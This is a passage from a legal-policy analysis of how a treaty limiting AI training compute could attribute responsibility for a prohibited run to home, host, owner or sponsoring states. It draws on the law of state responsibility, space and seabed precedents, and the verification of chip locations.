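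The Affiliates Rule would not identify a home state, because it adds up the shares held by listed companies, not the shares held by owners from each country. A treaty could adapt the method and treat a developer as belonging to any state whose companies and citizens together own at least half of it. Two states would then both be responsible for a developer owned equally by their companies or citizens, while no state would be responsible if owners from three countries held 40, 30 and 30 percent. Counting shares therefore works better as an addition to the headquarters test than as a replacement.

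### Why the export rules leave the home state alone

The most serious objection is that these American rules do not make a home state liable. BIS uses the location of headquarters to decide which customers to restrict. The companies that sell, own or operate the chips must then get a license, and Washington aims its threats against governments at those that tolerate evasion, which in practice probably means the countries hosting the chips. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia without the necessary license, the remote-access rule would give Washington grounds to punish the data center and perhaps to restrict Malaysia, but no claim against China.

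One government also sets these rules and can change them at will. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the agency would refuse licenses for certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The remote-access rule came ten months later, on the day President Trump left for a trip to meet President Xi. China objected to it as a unilateral measure and warned of countermeasures, according to Ardent.

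General international law does not fill the gap. The duty in *Corfu Channel* depended on control of territory, and a home state has no such control over a data center abroad. According to the official commentary on the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do in other countries nor forbids them to. Some UN human rights bodies take a stricter view, but an accuser that had to rely on such a disputed duty would have a weak case.

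The best reply is to put the duty in the treaty. Each party could promise to prevent prohibited runs anywhere by companies that are headquartered on its territory or whose ultimate parent is. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. It requires each party to apply its criminal law to its own nationals who break the ban abroad, but that provision covers only individuals, so drafters would have to add companies.

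The case would then be about the home state's own officials, as it is for a host. They would need to require companies to report every large run, wherever the chips are, and they would need to check the reports. This is hard because the home state has no building or electricity bill to inspect. The 2,000 chips in the running case would work for 1,104,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2.2 million, which an auditor could easily overlook in a large technology company's accounts. The home state could reasonably defend itself by showing that it had demanded reports, audited a fair sample and been deceived by a convincing false report.

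Orders to directors don't always work either. In 1965, the US Treasury told the American manufacturer Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers meant for China. The French directors went to court, which put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary, and the subsidiary went ahead with the deal. A host government that disagreed with a home state's order could do something similar with a data center. It is less likely to do so if both states have joined the treaty, since the host would then be protecting a run it had also promised to prevent.

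### When the company moves or has no clear owner

A company can change its headquarters, as some AI firms have done. The developer in the running case could move to another country at the end of the twelfth day, when the run had reached about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The run would then cross the ban's threshold on the fifteenth day, when the new home state had been responsible for it for less than three days. The old home state could say that no prohibited run had taken place while the company was there. This is the same trick as splitting a run between two hosts, except that the developer splits it over time.

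Drafters could deal with a developer that moves mid-run by forbidding states to let a developer begin a run that it plans to take over the limit. The old home state would then be in breach from the first day, and the move would not change that. The new home state would have its own duty to stop the run once it knew, or should have known, about it. A verifier would need evidence of the plan, but the training configuration usually shows how long the developer intends to train.

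A move before the run begins is harder to deal with, particularly if the company goes to a state outside the treaty. It would have to move more than its registered address, because a headquarters test depends on where the executives run the business. But some companies would do it if they stood to gain enough. The parties could respond by forbidding their data centers to supply large amounts of computing power to any company whose home state has not joined. That would work much like the US remote-access rule, with non-members of the treaty in place of the D:5 countries. It would not help if the company also found data centers in a state outside the treaty.

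A joint venture with three owners may have no ultimate parent, but it still has its own headquarters, and the US wording covers a company if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in a listed country. The greater danger is that the owners put the headquarters somewhere with weak supervision and make the decisions elsewhere. In *Barcelona Traction*, the judges accepted that courts sometimes look behind a company's separate legal identity to prevent fraud or the evasion of legal obligations, and thought that international law might allow the same in exceptional cases. It would be safer for a treaty to permit this expressly than to leave an accuser to argue that its case is exceptional.

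Even a perfect test of nationality would point mostly to the United States and China, where most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. Those two states would also be the only initial members of the draft treaty's council, so each government would often be judging a complaint against itself or its main rival. But these two governments are also the best placed to stop a large run, and they would have less reason to try if a rule let them pass the blame to Malaysia.

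## The view that only a state that ran or directed the training should answer

On this view, a state should answer for a training run only if it did the training itself or directed someone else to do it. A data center or headquarters in its territory is not enough, since either can connect a state to a run that no official knew about.

General international law already comes close to this view. It does not treat the conduct of every person and company linked to a state by nationality, residence or incorporation as the state's own, though in theory it could. The International Law Commission explained why in the official commentary on its 2001 articles, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012). The Commission wanted to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organization, and to recognize that people also act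 on their own account.

### The case for a narrow rule

No government can guarantee the behavior of every company connected to it. If the law required that guarantee, one developer's decision in the running case would put five states in violation of the ban, including some whose officials had never heard of the developer.

The other parties also need to know whether the government was behind the violation. If a ministry trained the model, the government has decided to cheat, and its other declarations are suspect too. If a company trained it without the government's knowledge, the government may want to stop the run as much as the other parties do. A rule that treats these cases alike could lead a rival to respond to a company's crime as if it were a hostile act by a state.

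Something like this happened in Greece in August 1923, when gunmen who were never identified killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and several others who were marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Italy blamed Greece and four days later shelled and occupied the island of Corfu, killing civilians. A commission of jurists later advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime on its territory only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or bring the criminal to justice.

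A broad rule could also discourage governments from reporting violations. A government that discovers a prohibited run by one of its own companies ought to report it, but it will hesitate if that means admitting its own breach of the treaty. A broad rule would also make it cheap to frame a rival. The training in the running case costs about $2.2 million, so a hostile government could secretly pay for a similar run in another country and then accuse that country of breaking the treaty.

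Governments already worry about false accusations over cyber operations. CCDCOE's *State responsibility*, a collection of national positions from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, includes a 2021 Russian statement that nobody should publicly blame a state without supplying technical evidence. Russia has an obvious interest in this position because it often faces such accusations, but the African Union also said in 2024 that the accuser must substantiate its claim. Denmark, however, holds that international law does not oblige an accuser to share its evidence.

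The narrow rule does not remove this danger. Anyone can confirm where a data center is, but proving that a ministry gave a secret order will often depend on intelligence, which can be wrong and which the accuser may refuse to publish.

### Four ways a run can become a state's act

The Commission's articles list the grounds on which conduct counts as a state's own. If none applies, the state is not responsible unless it has specifically promised to be. Four of the articles matter most for AI.

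**Article 4** covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and police forces. If a defense ministry's laboratory trains a prohibited model, the state has trained it. The same is true of a provincial government's computing center, even if the constitution gives the national government no power over the province. The state is responsible even if the laboratory hoped to sell the model. It is also responsible if the laboratory's director exceeded their orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their orders while acting in their official capacity. An employee who trains a model at home with their own money is acting privately.

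**Article 5** covers bodies that are not part of the state but that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales do not. Suppose a country's law lets a private company license large training runs. If the company approves a prohibited run, the approval counts as the state's, even if no official influenced the decision. Article 5 does not apply when the company trains its own chatbot.

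Article 8 covers private conduct carried out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct. If an intelligence agency tells a start-up to train a particular model, the training is the state's act, even though the start-up is private and training models is not a governmental function.

**Article 11** covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state. A government would do much the same if it discovered a private run on the tenth day, took over the developer's cloud account and had the engineers finish the training.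 If it clearly accepted the whole run as its own, the Commission's reasoning would support holding it responsible from the first day.

Under Article 11, a minister could praise the developer without making the run an act of the state. The law is less clear if the government starts using the finished model. In 2002, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the case of a suspect whom unknown men had seized in Serbia and Montenegro and delivered to the NATO-led peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Drawing on the Commission's principles, the judges found that the force was a "mere beneficiary" and had not adopted the kidnapping as its own. By that reasoning, a ministry could buy access to an illegally trained model without becoming responsible for the run. Treaty drafters could close this gap by making a government's knowing use of such a model a separate violation.

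### How much control is enough

Most arguments about government involvement in a private run would depend on what "control" means in Article 8. Two international courts have disagreed about what control requires.

In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them choose targets. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. To be responsible for those, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The contras depended heavily on American help, but they could have committed the abuses without American direction.

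The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges took a different view in 1999. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for war crimes, and the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian war was international. The answer depended on how closely Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges thought the *Nicaragua* test was too strict for an organized group with its own chain of command, and that "overall control" of such a group was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise military operations, not just provide money and equipment, but it did not have to order each operation. The judges feared that under a stricter test, states could avoid responsibility by giving no specific instructions.

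In 2007, the International Court of Justice applied the effective control test again, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over genocide during the same war. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. The government in Belgrade, for which Serbia had to answer in court, had given those forces extensive military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries. But the court found that Bosnia had not proved that this government ordered the massacre or controlled the operations in which it took place, so it did not attribute the killings to Serbia.

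The International Court of Justice (2007) rejected the *Tadić* test of overall control for several reasons. The tribunal that devised it tried individuals and had not needed to settle when a state is responsible. The test might suit the separate question of whether a war is international. As a test of responsibility, it stretched the connection between a state's officials and the wrongful act "almost to breaking point".

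The judges also allowed a state to be held responsible for everything a group does, without proof that it ordered each operation, if the group depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. Such dependence is very hard to prove. The Bosnian Serb leaders had sometimes disagreed with Belgrade about strategy, which was evidence of some real independence. A shell company whose only staff are intelligence officers might qualify, but a working AI company with its own managers and customers probably would not.

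Bosnia also argued for a looser test because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and space. The judges replied that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. An accuser therefore could not get a looser test by citing the dangers of advanced AI, but states could agree to one in a treaty.

The choice between overall control and effective control as the test would matter most for a company in a national AI program. Suppose a ministry pays most of the company's costs, helps set its research goals and sends officials to its monthly planning meetings, while the engineers decide which models to train. If they start a prohibited run without telling the ministry, the state probably has overall control of the company but not effective control of the run. Effective control seems the fairer test for an accusation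 that the government itself broke the limit, but it lets officials shield the state from responsibility by never discussing individual runs.

### Why state ownership is not enough

According to the Commission's commentary, international law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when the owner is a state. A government can found a company by special law and own all its shares without becoming responsible for everything the company does.

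The commentary relies largely on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up after the hostage crisis. In one case, Iran's state-owned oil company had taken property, but nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the company to do so, so the taking was not attributable to Iran on that basis. In other cases, the tribunal held Iran responsible because the company was exercising public powers or because the state was using its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. An accuser therefore needs to show how the government used its shares as well as how many it holds.

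Baetens (2021) points out that state-owned companies don't fit neatly into the distinction between public and private on which international law relies, and that states might use them to get around their obligations. The exception for fraud and evasion that the judges accepted in *Barcelona Traction* offers some protection. Some tribunals hearing foreign investors' claims against governments have gone further. In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), for example, the tribunal was willing to presume that a company acted for the state because the government owned more than half of it.

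An AI treaty could adopt a similar presumption but let the government rebut it. A state that owned most of a developer would have to show that it had not directed the run. This seems reasonable, because the government can get the board papers and the accuser usually cannot. It would also give governments a reason to keep good records of how they vote as shareholders.

### Four versions of the running case

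Suppose the home state has some part in the run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the treaty contains no special rule on attribution.

If a state laboratory rents the chips, the whole run is the home state's act under Article 4, even if the run is split between two host states. Giving the laboratory its own budget and legal personality does not change this if the laboratory is really part of the government. A public university would be a harder case, because the answer depends on the university's position in the country's law and practice.

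When a state-owned firm rents the computing power for a run, even a 60 percent government stake in the firm does not by itself make the run the state's act. If government-appointed directors approve an annual budget that includes "computing services", the accuser still has little evidence that the state directed the run. If the ministry uses its votes to make the firm train the model, Article 8 applies.

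**A private firm receives subsidized computing power.** Suppose the government pays 80 percent of the bill, or about $1.8 million, under a program open to any local AI company. The firm could not have afforded the run otherwise, but the run is still not the state's act. That would be true even under the overall control test in *Tadić*, which requires more than financing and equipment. The subsidy is the government's own conduct, however, and a treaty could forbid governments to fund prohibited runs, as the draft already does for banned research.

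**A private firm trains the model under a government contract.** If the contract specifies the model and its size, the government has instructed the firm, and Article 8 makes the run an act of the state. Officials do not also have to supervise the engineers.

Government contracts are often less specific. A ministry might order a model that can translate intercepted phone calls and leave the training to the firm. If the firm could have met the order with a lawful run but chose a larger one, the state has a good defense. A state that gives lawful instructions does not generally accept the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. But if both sides knew that the model would take at least 10^24 FLOP to train, the ministry in effect ordered the violation.

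The contract might also cap the run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A firm that continued to 1.6 × 10^24 would have far exceeded its instructions, and the excess would probably be the firm's own act. But if ministry officials were running the project day by day, the state would still answer for the excess. According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable to it even when those involved ignore particular instructions.

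### If no government was involved

The main objection to the narrow view is that it would not treat a purely private run as any state's act. In the original running case, a private developer rents chips from a private company and pays with its own money. If states had promised only not to conduct prohibited runs themselves, all five states could truthfully say they had kept their promise, even though the developer would still have the model. A government that wanted such a model could hint that it would welcome one and deliberately avoid asking for it.

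Supporters of the narrow view can reply that a treaty should also oblige states to prevent private runs, as the draft does by forbidding parties to permit them. The accuser can then base its case on the officials' failure to prevent the run, as Schmid and Erceiş explain.

The Bosnian case shows that a state can be held responsible for failing to prevent acts that are not attributable to it. The judges did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but they found that it had broken its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent them. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the convention had, and it must have known that there was a serious risk of genocide. The European Union's negotiator met Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, on 14 July 1995, while the killings were under way, and pressed for access to the people of Srebrenica. Yet Serbia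 could not show that it had done anything to prevent the massacre.

The massacre took place outside Serbia, but that was no defense. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the duty applies wherever a state can take appropriate steps to meet it. How much a state must do depends partly on its influence over the people involved, including its political and financial links to them. If an AI treaty worked the same way, a home state could be in breach over a run in foreign data centers. The subsidy in the third version does not make the run the government's act, but the government could threaten to withdraw it, so it would have to do more to stop the firm.

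The judges also refused to let a state excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. In the running case, if the international body warned both host states on the tenth day, host state A could not defend its inaction by saying that the chips in host state B would have carried the run past the limit anyway. The run would have stayed under the limit if both states had cut the power.

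A duty to prevent is breached only if the forbidden event happens, so a careless government would not breach it if the developer happened to stop after fourteen days, at about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A treaty therefore also needs duties that apply earlier, such as the draft's requirement that inspectors approve large runs in advance. The judges also stressed that they were interpreting the Genocide Convention and were not announcing a general duty to prevent wrongs by others.

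The consequences of failing to prevent can also be lighter. Bosnia won a declaration that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but no compensation, because the judges could not conclude that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had tried. An accuser in a training case would probably care less about money than about the model, which someone could copy or use long after the run ended. Drafters could require any state that failed to prevent a prohibited run to shut it down and have every copy of the model within its reach deleted.

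## Sharing responsibility among states, or naming one in advance

If an accuser has to pick one of the five states in the running case, that state will probably say a lot about the failings of the other four.

A treaty could avoid this problem by letting the accuser hold every contributing state responsible, or by requiring those states to decide, before a run begins, which of them will be responsible for it.

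### Helping another state to break the rules

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful for the helper. According to the Commission's commentary, the helper must also have intended its aid to make the act easier. The aid need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly.

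Lending territory can count as aid. In 1986, American aircraft took off from British bases to bomb targets in Libya, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that it had not helped anyone break the law, because the raid was lawful self-defense.

Suppose a laboratory belonging to the home state trains the model in the running case. If officials in host state A know the laboratory's plan and approve the site so that the run can go ahead, state A is responsible under Article 16. If they believe the laboratory is modeling the weather, state A is not responsible, because a state that gives aid does not normally accept the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Article 16 also does not apply if state A never joined the treaty, since the run would not have been wrongful if state A had carried it out.

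Article 16's biggest limitation is that it covers only help to another state. In the original running case, the developer is private and no government directed it, so there may be no wrongful act by another state for the host to assist. In that case, even a host that knowingly helped the developer would be responsible only if it broke some other rule, such as the draft treaty's promise not to permit prohibited runs.

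The International Court of Justice will not decide a claim against one state if it would first have to rule that an absent state acted unlawfully. An accuser could lose its case against host state A simply because the home state refused to come to court. A treaty could avoid this by giving its own council authority over all the parties.

### When several states are responsible

Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can pursue any of them. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly administered Nauru while phosphate mining ruined much of the island. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the other two should also be in court. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed in 1992. Australia then agreed to pay the full claim in installments, and the other two governments later contributed.

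The same reasoning would apply if the home state and host state A ran a joint laboratory. Any training run there would be an act of both states, and the accuser could pursue either one for the whole run.

But the two hosts in the running case did not act together. Each failed to supervise its own site, so each committed a separate breach. The Commission gives the example of several countries that separately pollute the same river, where each is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

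A host can expect little leniency on the ground that others were also at fault. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but the court did not reduce what Albania owed for failing to warn the ships. The Commission left open whether states in this position are jointly and severally liable, which would let the injured state recover the full amount from any one of them.

### The Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility

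*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2019), a proposal by a group of international lawyers that the *European Journal of International Law* published in 2020, tries to fill this gap. Under its principles, states share responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to a harm that cannot be divided among them, including one that none could have caused alone. The two hosts fit this description well, because neither site's half of the run crossed the ban's threshold.

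The injured party could then claim full reparation from any of the responsible states, and the state that paid could recover money from the others. A state whose contribution was negligible would not have to pay compensation.

Nollkaemper and colleagues would also make it easier to hold a state responsible for helping another. They would drop the Commission's requirement of intent and ask only whether the state "knew or should have known" the circumstances. They argue that intent can be impossible to prove when governments work in secret, and acknowledge that their test departs from the Commission's approach. A host state that ignored obvious warnings about a foreign government's laboratory would be responsible under their test, but perhaps not under Article 16.

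Some of their other rules would suit an AI treaty. Each responsible state would have to stop its own part in the violation and try to make the others stop theirs. A state that could not undo the harm itself would have to press those that could. For example, after cutting the power, host state A would have to urge host state B to do the same, and every responsible state would have to press whoever held a copy of the model to delete it.

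However, the principles would not apply to most prohibited runs, because they require material or moral damage and exclude the purely legal injury that comes with any breach. If the finished model is unused on a server, the run has broken the treaty but may not have damaged anything yet. The principles would apply only after the model had done harm, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent that harm.

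General international law is more helpful here. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. A breach that seriously undermines such a treaty injures every other party, and each of them can demand that the breach stop. An AI treaty could keep that rule, add the sharing rules from the principles, and treat the completed model as the harm that the responsible states must undo.

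Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticizes both sets of rules for failing to do justice to weaker states. He also objects that the guiding principles do not cover responsibility shared between states and multinational companies. That gap matters in the running case, where two companies did nearly all the work. A treaty that made five governments share responsibility would still need penalties for the developer and the chip company.

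### The launching state

Space law already makes several states responsible for one private project. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out, so an accuser does not have to prove that a government directed the company. States must also authorize and continually supervise those companies.

A second treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), determines which states pay for damage. The text in *SPS International Agreements* defines a "launching State" as one that launches a space object or procures its launch, or one from whose territory or facility the launch takes place. Launching states are absolutely liable for damage on the ground, so the injured state need not prove that anyone was careless. If several states launch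 an object together, they are jointly and severally liable, and a state that only provides the territory or facility counts as one of them.

An AI treaty could define a "training state" in the same way.

| Part of the definition | Closest match in the running case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Home state and perhaps staff state | Only if the treaty treats a company's training as its state's |
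| Procures the launch | Home state | Well if a ministry ordered the run, doubtful if only a private company did |
| Provides territory | Host states A and B | Well |
| Provides a facility | Owner state | Doubtful, because the chips belong to a company and not to the state |

Only the two host states clearly fit the definition, so copying it word for word would mostly revive the host-state view in a stricter form. Space lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its private companies buys it. To include the other states, drafters would have to say that ordering a run, supplying its chips or carrying it out counts even when a private company does it.

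Absolute liability would also be harsh on the hosts. A government would notice a rocket launch from its territory but could easily miss a thousand chips in a rented hall. If the developer declared two lawful projects and deceived every inspector, each host would still be liable for the whole run. It seems fairer to reserve absolute liability for damage a model causes and apply a due diligence standard to the run itself.

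There is little evidence of how sharing responsibility would work in practice. The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor that broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. But the satellite was known to be Soviet and no other state had taken part in the launch, so the case did not test joint liability.

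### Choosing one state to register the project

Even when several states share liability for a satellite, one of them must register it. Under the *Launch Registration Convention Text*, launching states "shall jointly determine which one of them shall register the object". The registering state has jurisdiction and control over the satellite unless the launching states make a separate agreement. The other launching states remain liable for damage.

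This combination would work well for training runs. Before inspectors approved a large run, the states connected to it would have to name one of themselves as its registering state. That state would collect the reports, answer the verifier's questions and order the developer to stop if necessary. The home state would often be the natural choice because it has jurisdiction over the directors. If no state accepted the role, the run could not begin.

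States do not always register what they launch. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) counts almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began. Its register lists 15,550 of them, which is over 90 percent but leaves out more than a thousand. An unregistered training run would be harder to find than an unregistered satellite, which people can see with a telescope, and the run's developer would have a strong reason to hide it.

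A treaty therefore needs a rule for runs that nobody registers. The simplest would be to hold every connected state responsible unless it could show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the run. Each government would then have a reason to require registration of runs on its territory or by its companies, because it could be held responsible for an unregistered one.

Registration would also make the split run harder to disguise. If the developer declared two projects, each would need a registering state, which would have to ask whether the project was connected to any other. The developer could still lie, but it would be lying to a government that had agreed to take responsibility for the result.

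### Sponsors of deep-seabed mining

Mining companies on the deep seabed work outside every state's territory, so no host state can supervise them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

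No state has to sponsor anyone. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that nationality and control are not enough, because the state must also choose to accept the role. Under the same rule for AI, a state would not be answerable for a training run merely because the developer had its headquarters there. It would have to sign as the run's sponsor before the developer could start.

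The Pacific island state of Nauru prompted the opinion because it wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared it might not be able to afford the cost of an accident. The judges held sponsors to a standard of due diligence, so a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage the company causes. Sponsors acting together can be jointly and severally liable, though Nollkaemper and colleagues point out that this comes from the convention's express wording, not from general law.

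The judges held developing countries to the same basic standard as rich ones because they feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter supervision. They warned that this would spread "sponsoring States 'of convenience'". An AI developer could do the same by creating a subsidiary in a state with a few officials and no AI experts, and asking that state to sign.

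The requirement of a second sponsor ought to prevent this, but the convention does not define effective control. On one reading, the state that incorporates and regulates the company has control, so a subsidiary would rarely need a second sponsor. On the other, control depends on who owns, finances and manages the company, so the parent company's state would usually have to sponsor the subsidiary as well. The dispute over a state's effective control of armed groups is a separate one, although it uses the same term.

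The Seabed Authority has mostly accepted the narrower, regulatory reading in practice. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining. Both companies are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, but Canada sponsors neither. Under the economic reading, the Authority would probably have required Canada's sponsorship too.

In April 2025, another subsidiary of the same group applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed under American law. The United States has not joined the convention, so the company could apply without the Authority's approval. AI developers could try to bypass the treaty in the same way if a state with plenty of chips stayed out of it.

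An AI treaty should at least define control from the start. It could require signatures from the states where the developer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, using the test in the US chip export rules. Nauru and Canada would both have had to sign under such a rule. A parent company in a member state could no longer use a small subsidiary to avoid responsibility.

### A representative who can be questioned

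The EU's AI Act also requires someone to be named in advance, although that is a person or company instead of a state. Before a provider from outside the EU puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with regulators. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

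A treaty could require foreign developers to appoint a similar representative in each host state. Officials could then question someone who had read the training plans, which a landlord who supplies only space and electricity could not be expected to have done. The representative might be a local law firm with little technical knowledge, so the treaty would need to set qualifications for the role.

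The EU rule would not cover a secret training run, because it applies only once the provider is about to offer the model in the EU. It also exempts open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The running case's model took about a sixth of that, so the developer could probably avoid appointing anyone by releasing it as open source. A treaty would have to require the appointment before training began and allow no such exemption.

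### What a report or a silence reveals

The representative's duty to resign and inform the regulator resembles a test that Baker and colleagues suggest for finding out who is to blame. They expect cloud providers and host governments to notice violations sooner than an international verifier would, and a treaty could require those providers and governments to report what they find. Suspicion then falls on whomever a provider or government reports, or on the provider or government itself if it stays silent about a violation.

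Baker and colleagues suggest this approach in a few sentences, without working out the details. They apply it to whether the provider or its customer is at fault, and to whether a government was behind a company's violation. For example, if the home state reports one of its own developers on the fifth day, it probably did not order the run. If the state had the training plans on file and said nothing, it would need to explain its silence.

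A silence is only good evidence if an innocent party would probably have spoken. Suppose that one in ten hosts of undeclared runs is complicit, and that a complicit host stays silent 95 percent of the time. If an innocent host with good inspectors notices and reports a run 90 percent of the time, then:

- Complicit and silent: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Innocent and silent: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09
- Chance that a silent host is complicit: 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.09) ≈ 51 percent

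Now suppose the tenant encrypts everything and the host has no right to inspect, so an innocent host notices and reports only 10 percent of the time. Innocent and silent hosts then make up 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the total. The chance that a silent host is complicit falls to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.81), or about 10 percent, almost the same as before anyone considered the silence. These figures are invented, but they show why the verifier has to find out what the host could see before drawing any conclusion.

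In the running case, host state A could have noticed an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips but not the other half of the run. Its silence might support an accusation that it tolerated an unapproved run, but would be weak evidence that it knew about a prohibited one. Silence after a warning about the second site would be much more suspicious.

A report can also mislead. A provider that helped the developer from the beginning might report it on the twenty-second day, when discovery seems likely. By then it would have earned about $2.1 million of the $2.2 million in rent, and the run would have been over the limit for a week. If the verifier accepted the report at face value, the provider would keep the money and look honest. A provider could also invent a violation to damage a customer that had moved to a competitor, and a government could invent one to embarrass a rival.

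The verifier should therefore treat a report as a lead to check. It should ask when the reporter first knew, and compare the report with evidence the reporter does not control. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding whistleblowers only if someone can independently confirm their allegations. If the findings remain unclear, they suggest asking for clarification and then investigating the suspicious site or company more closely.

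A broad rule of responsibility discourages governments from reporting a prohibited run, so a treaty could release a state from its share of responsibility if it reports early, tells the truth and helps to stop the run. A state that reports late might be released from only part of its share.

### Does sharing weaken responsibility?

A common worry about shared responsibility is that each state's share becomes too small to matter. The Dutch court rulings on Srebrenica are an example. Dutch peacekeepers had not let 350 Muslim men stay in their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed the men. Nollkaemper and colleagues recount that a district court held the Netherlands fully responsible for the deaths. An appeals court reduced its liability to 30 percent of the loss, based on the men's chances of surviving if the peacekeepers had acted properly, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut this to 10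 percent in 2019.

These courts used Dutch law. Under the Guiding Principles, the deaths might count as a single indivisible harm, and the relatives could then claim the full amount from any state that shared responsibility. This joint and several liability prevents dilution because the states divide the bill among themselves only after the injured party has been paid.

In a training case, an accuser wants money much less than it wants someone to stop the run and find the copies of the model. If five governments share responsibility, each may wait for another to act. Naming one state in advance helps because everyone knows who has to act first. The others should keep their own duties, since the named state may be unable to cut off power in another country or may secretly want the run to continue.

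The opposite worry is that sharing makes each state's burden too large. Suppose the verifier spends $3 million tracing and deleting every copy of the model, and all five states are equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, the verifier could collect the full amount from host state A. If two of the other states each repaid A their $600,000 share but the remaining two refused, A would bear $1.8 million instead of its own $600,000 share. The verifier might well pursue a small host because the home state was too powerful to pressure.

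States have resisted this kind of exposure to liability before. According to Nollkaemper and colleagues, members of what is now the EU opposed a general rule of joint and several liability during the law of the sea negotiations. Nauru wanted to know the limits of its liability before it would sponsor a mining company.

But states do accept heavy liability when the terms suit them. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the space liability convention, which sets no ceiling on compensation. Nauru went ahead with its sponsorship after the judges confirmed that a careful sponsor would not be liable. An AI treaty could offer the same defense, and could also cap what a state must pay for a run its government did not direct.

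The law of the sea negotiations produced a compromise that might suit AI even better. When the EU and its member states have both joined the convention, other parties can ask which of them is responsible for a given matter. If they fail to answer within a reasonable time or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable. In the running case, the verifier would ask the five states which of them was responsible for the run. They could limit their liability by agreeing on one state and handing over the evidence for their choice, but if they all blamed one another, each would be fully liable.

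## What hardware evidence reveals about where the run took place

If all five states in the running case blame one another, the verifier must first establish where the computation happened. To do this, it has to connect the run to particular chips and show which country those chips were in during the run. Most kinds of evidence help with only one of these tasks.

### Registries and serial numbers

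Manufacturers give every AI chip a serial number, and recent chips also carry a secret cryptographic key for authenticating them. A registry would list each chip's number, its owner and the site where it should be. An inspector who found 1,000 chips in host state A could then look up who owned them and so identify the owner state.

Nobody has built such a registry yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS, the US export control agency, set one up for US exports. Ideally it would also cover resales between other countries, but foreign dealers and governments would have to cooperate. Without their cooperation, it would show only where a chip went on its first sale. Singapore had this problem in 2025, when the authorities knew that servers that might contain restricted Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia, but not whether they had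 gone on to another country (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

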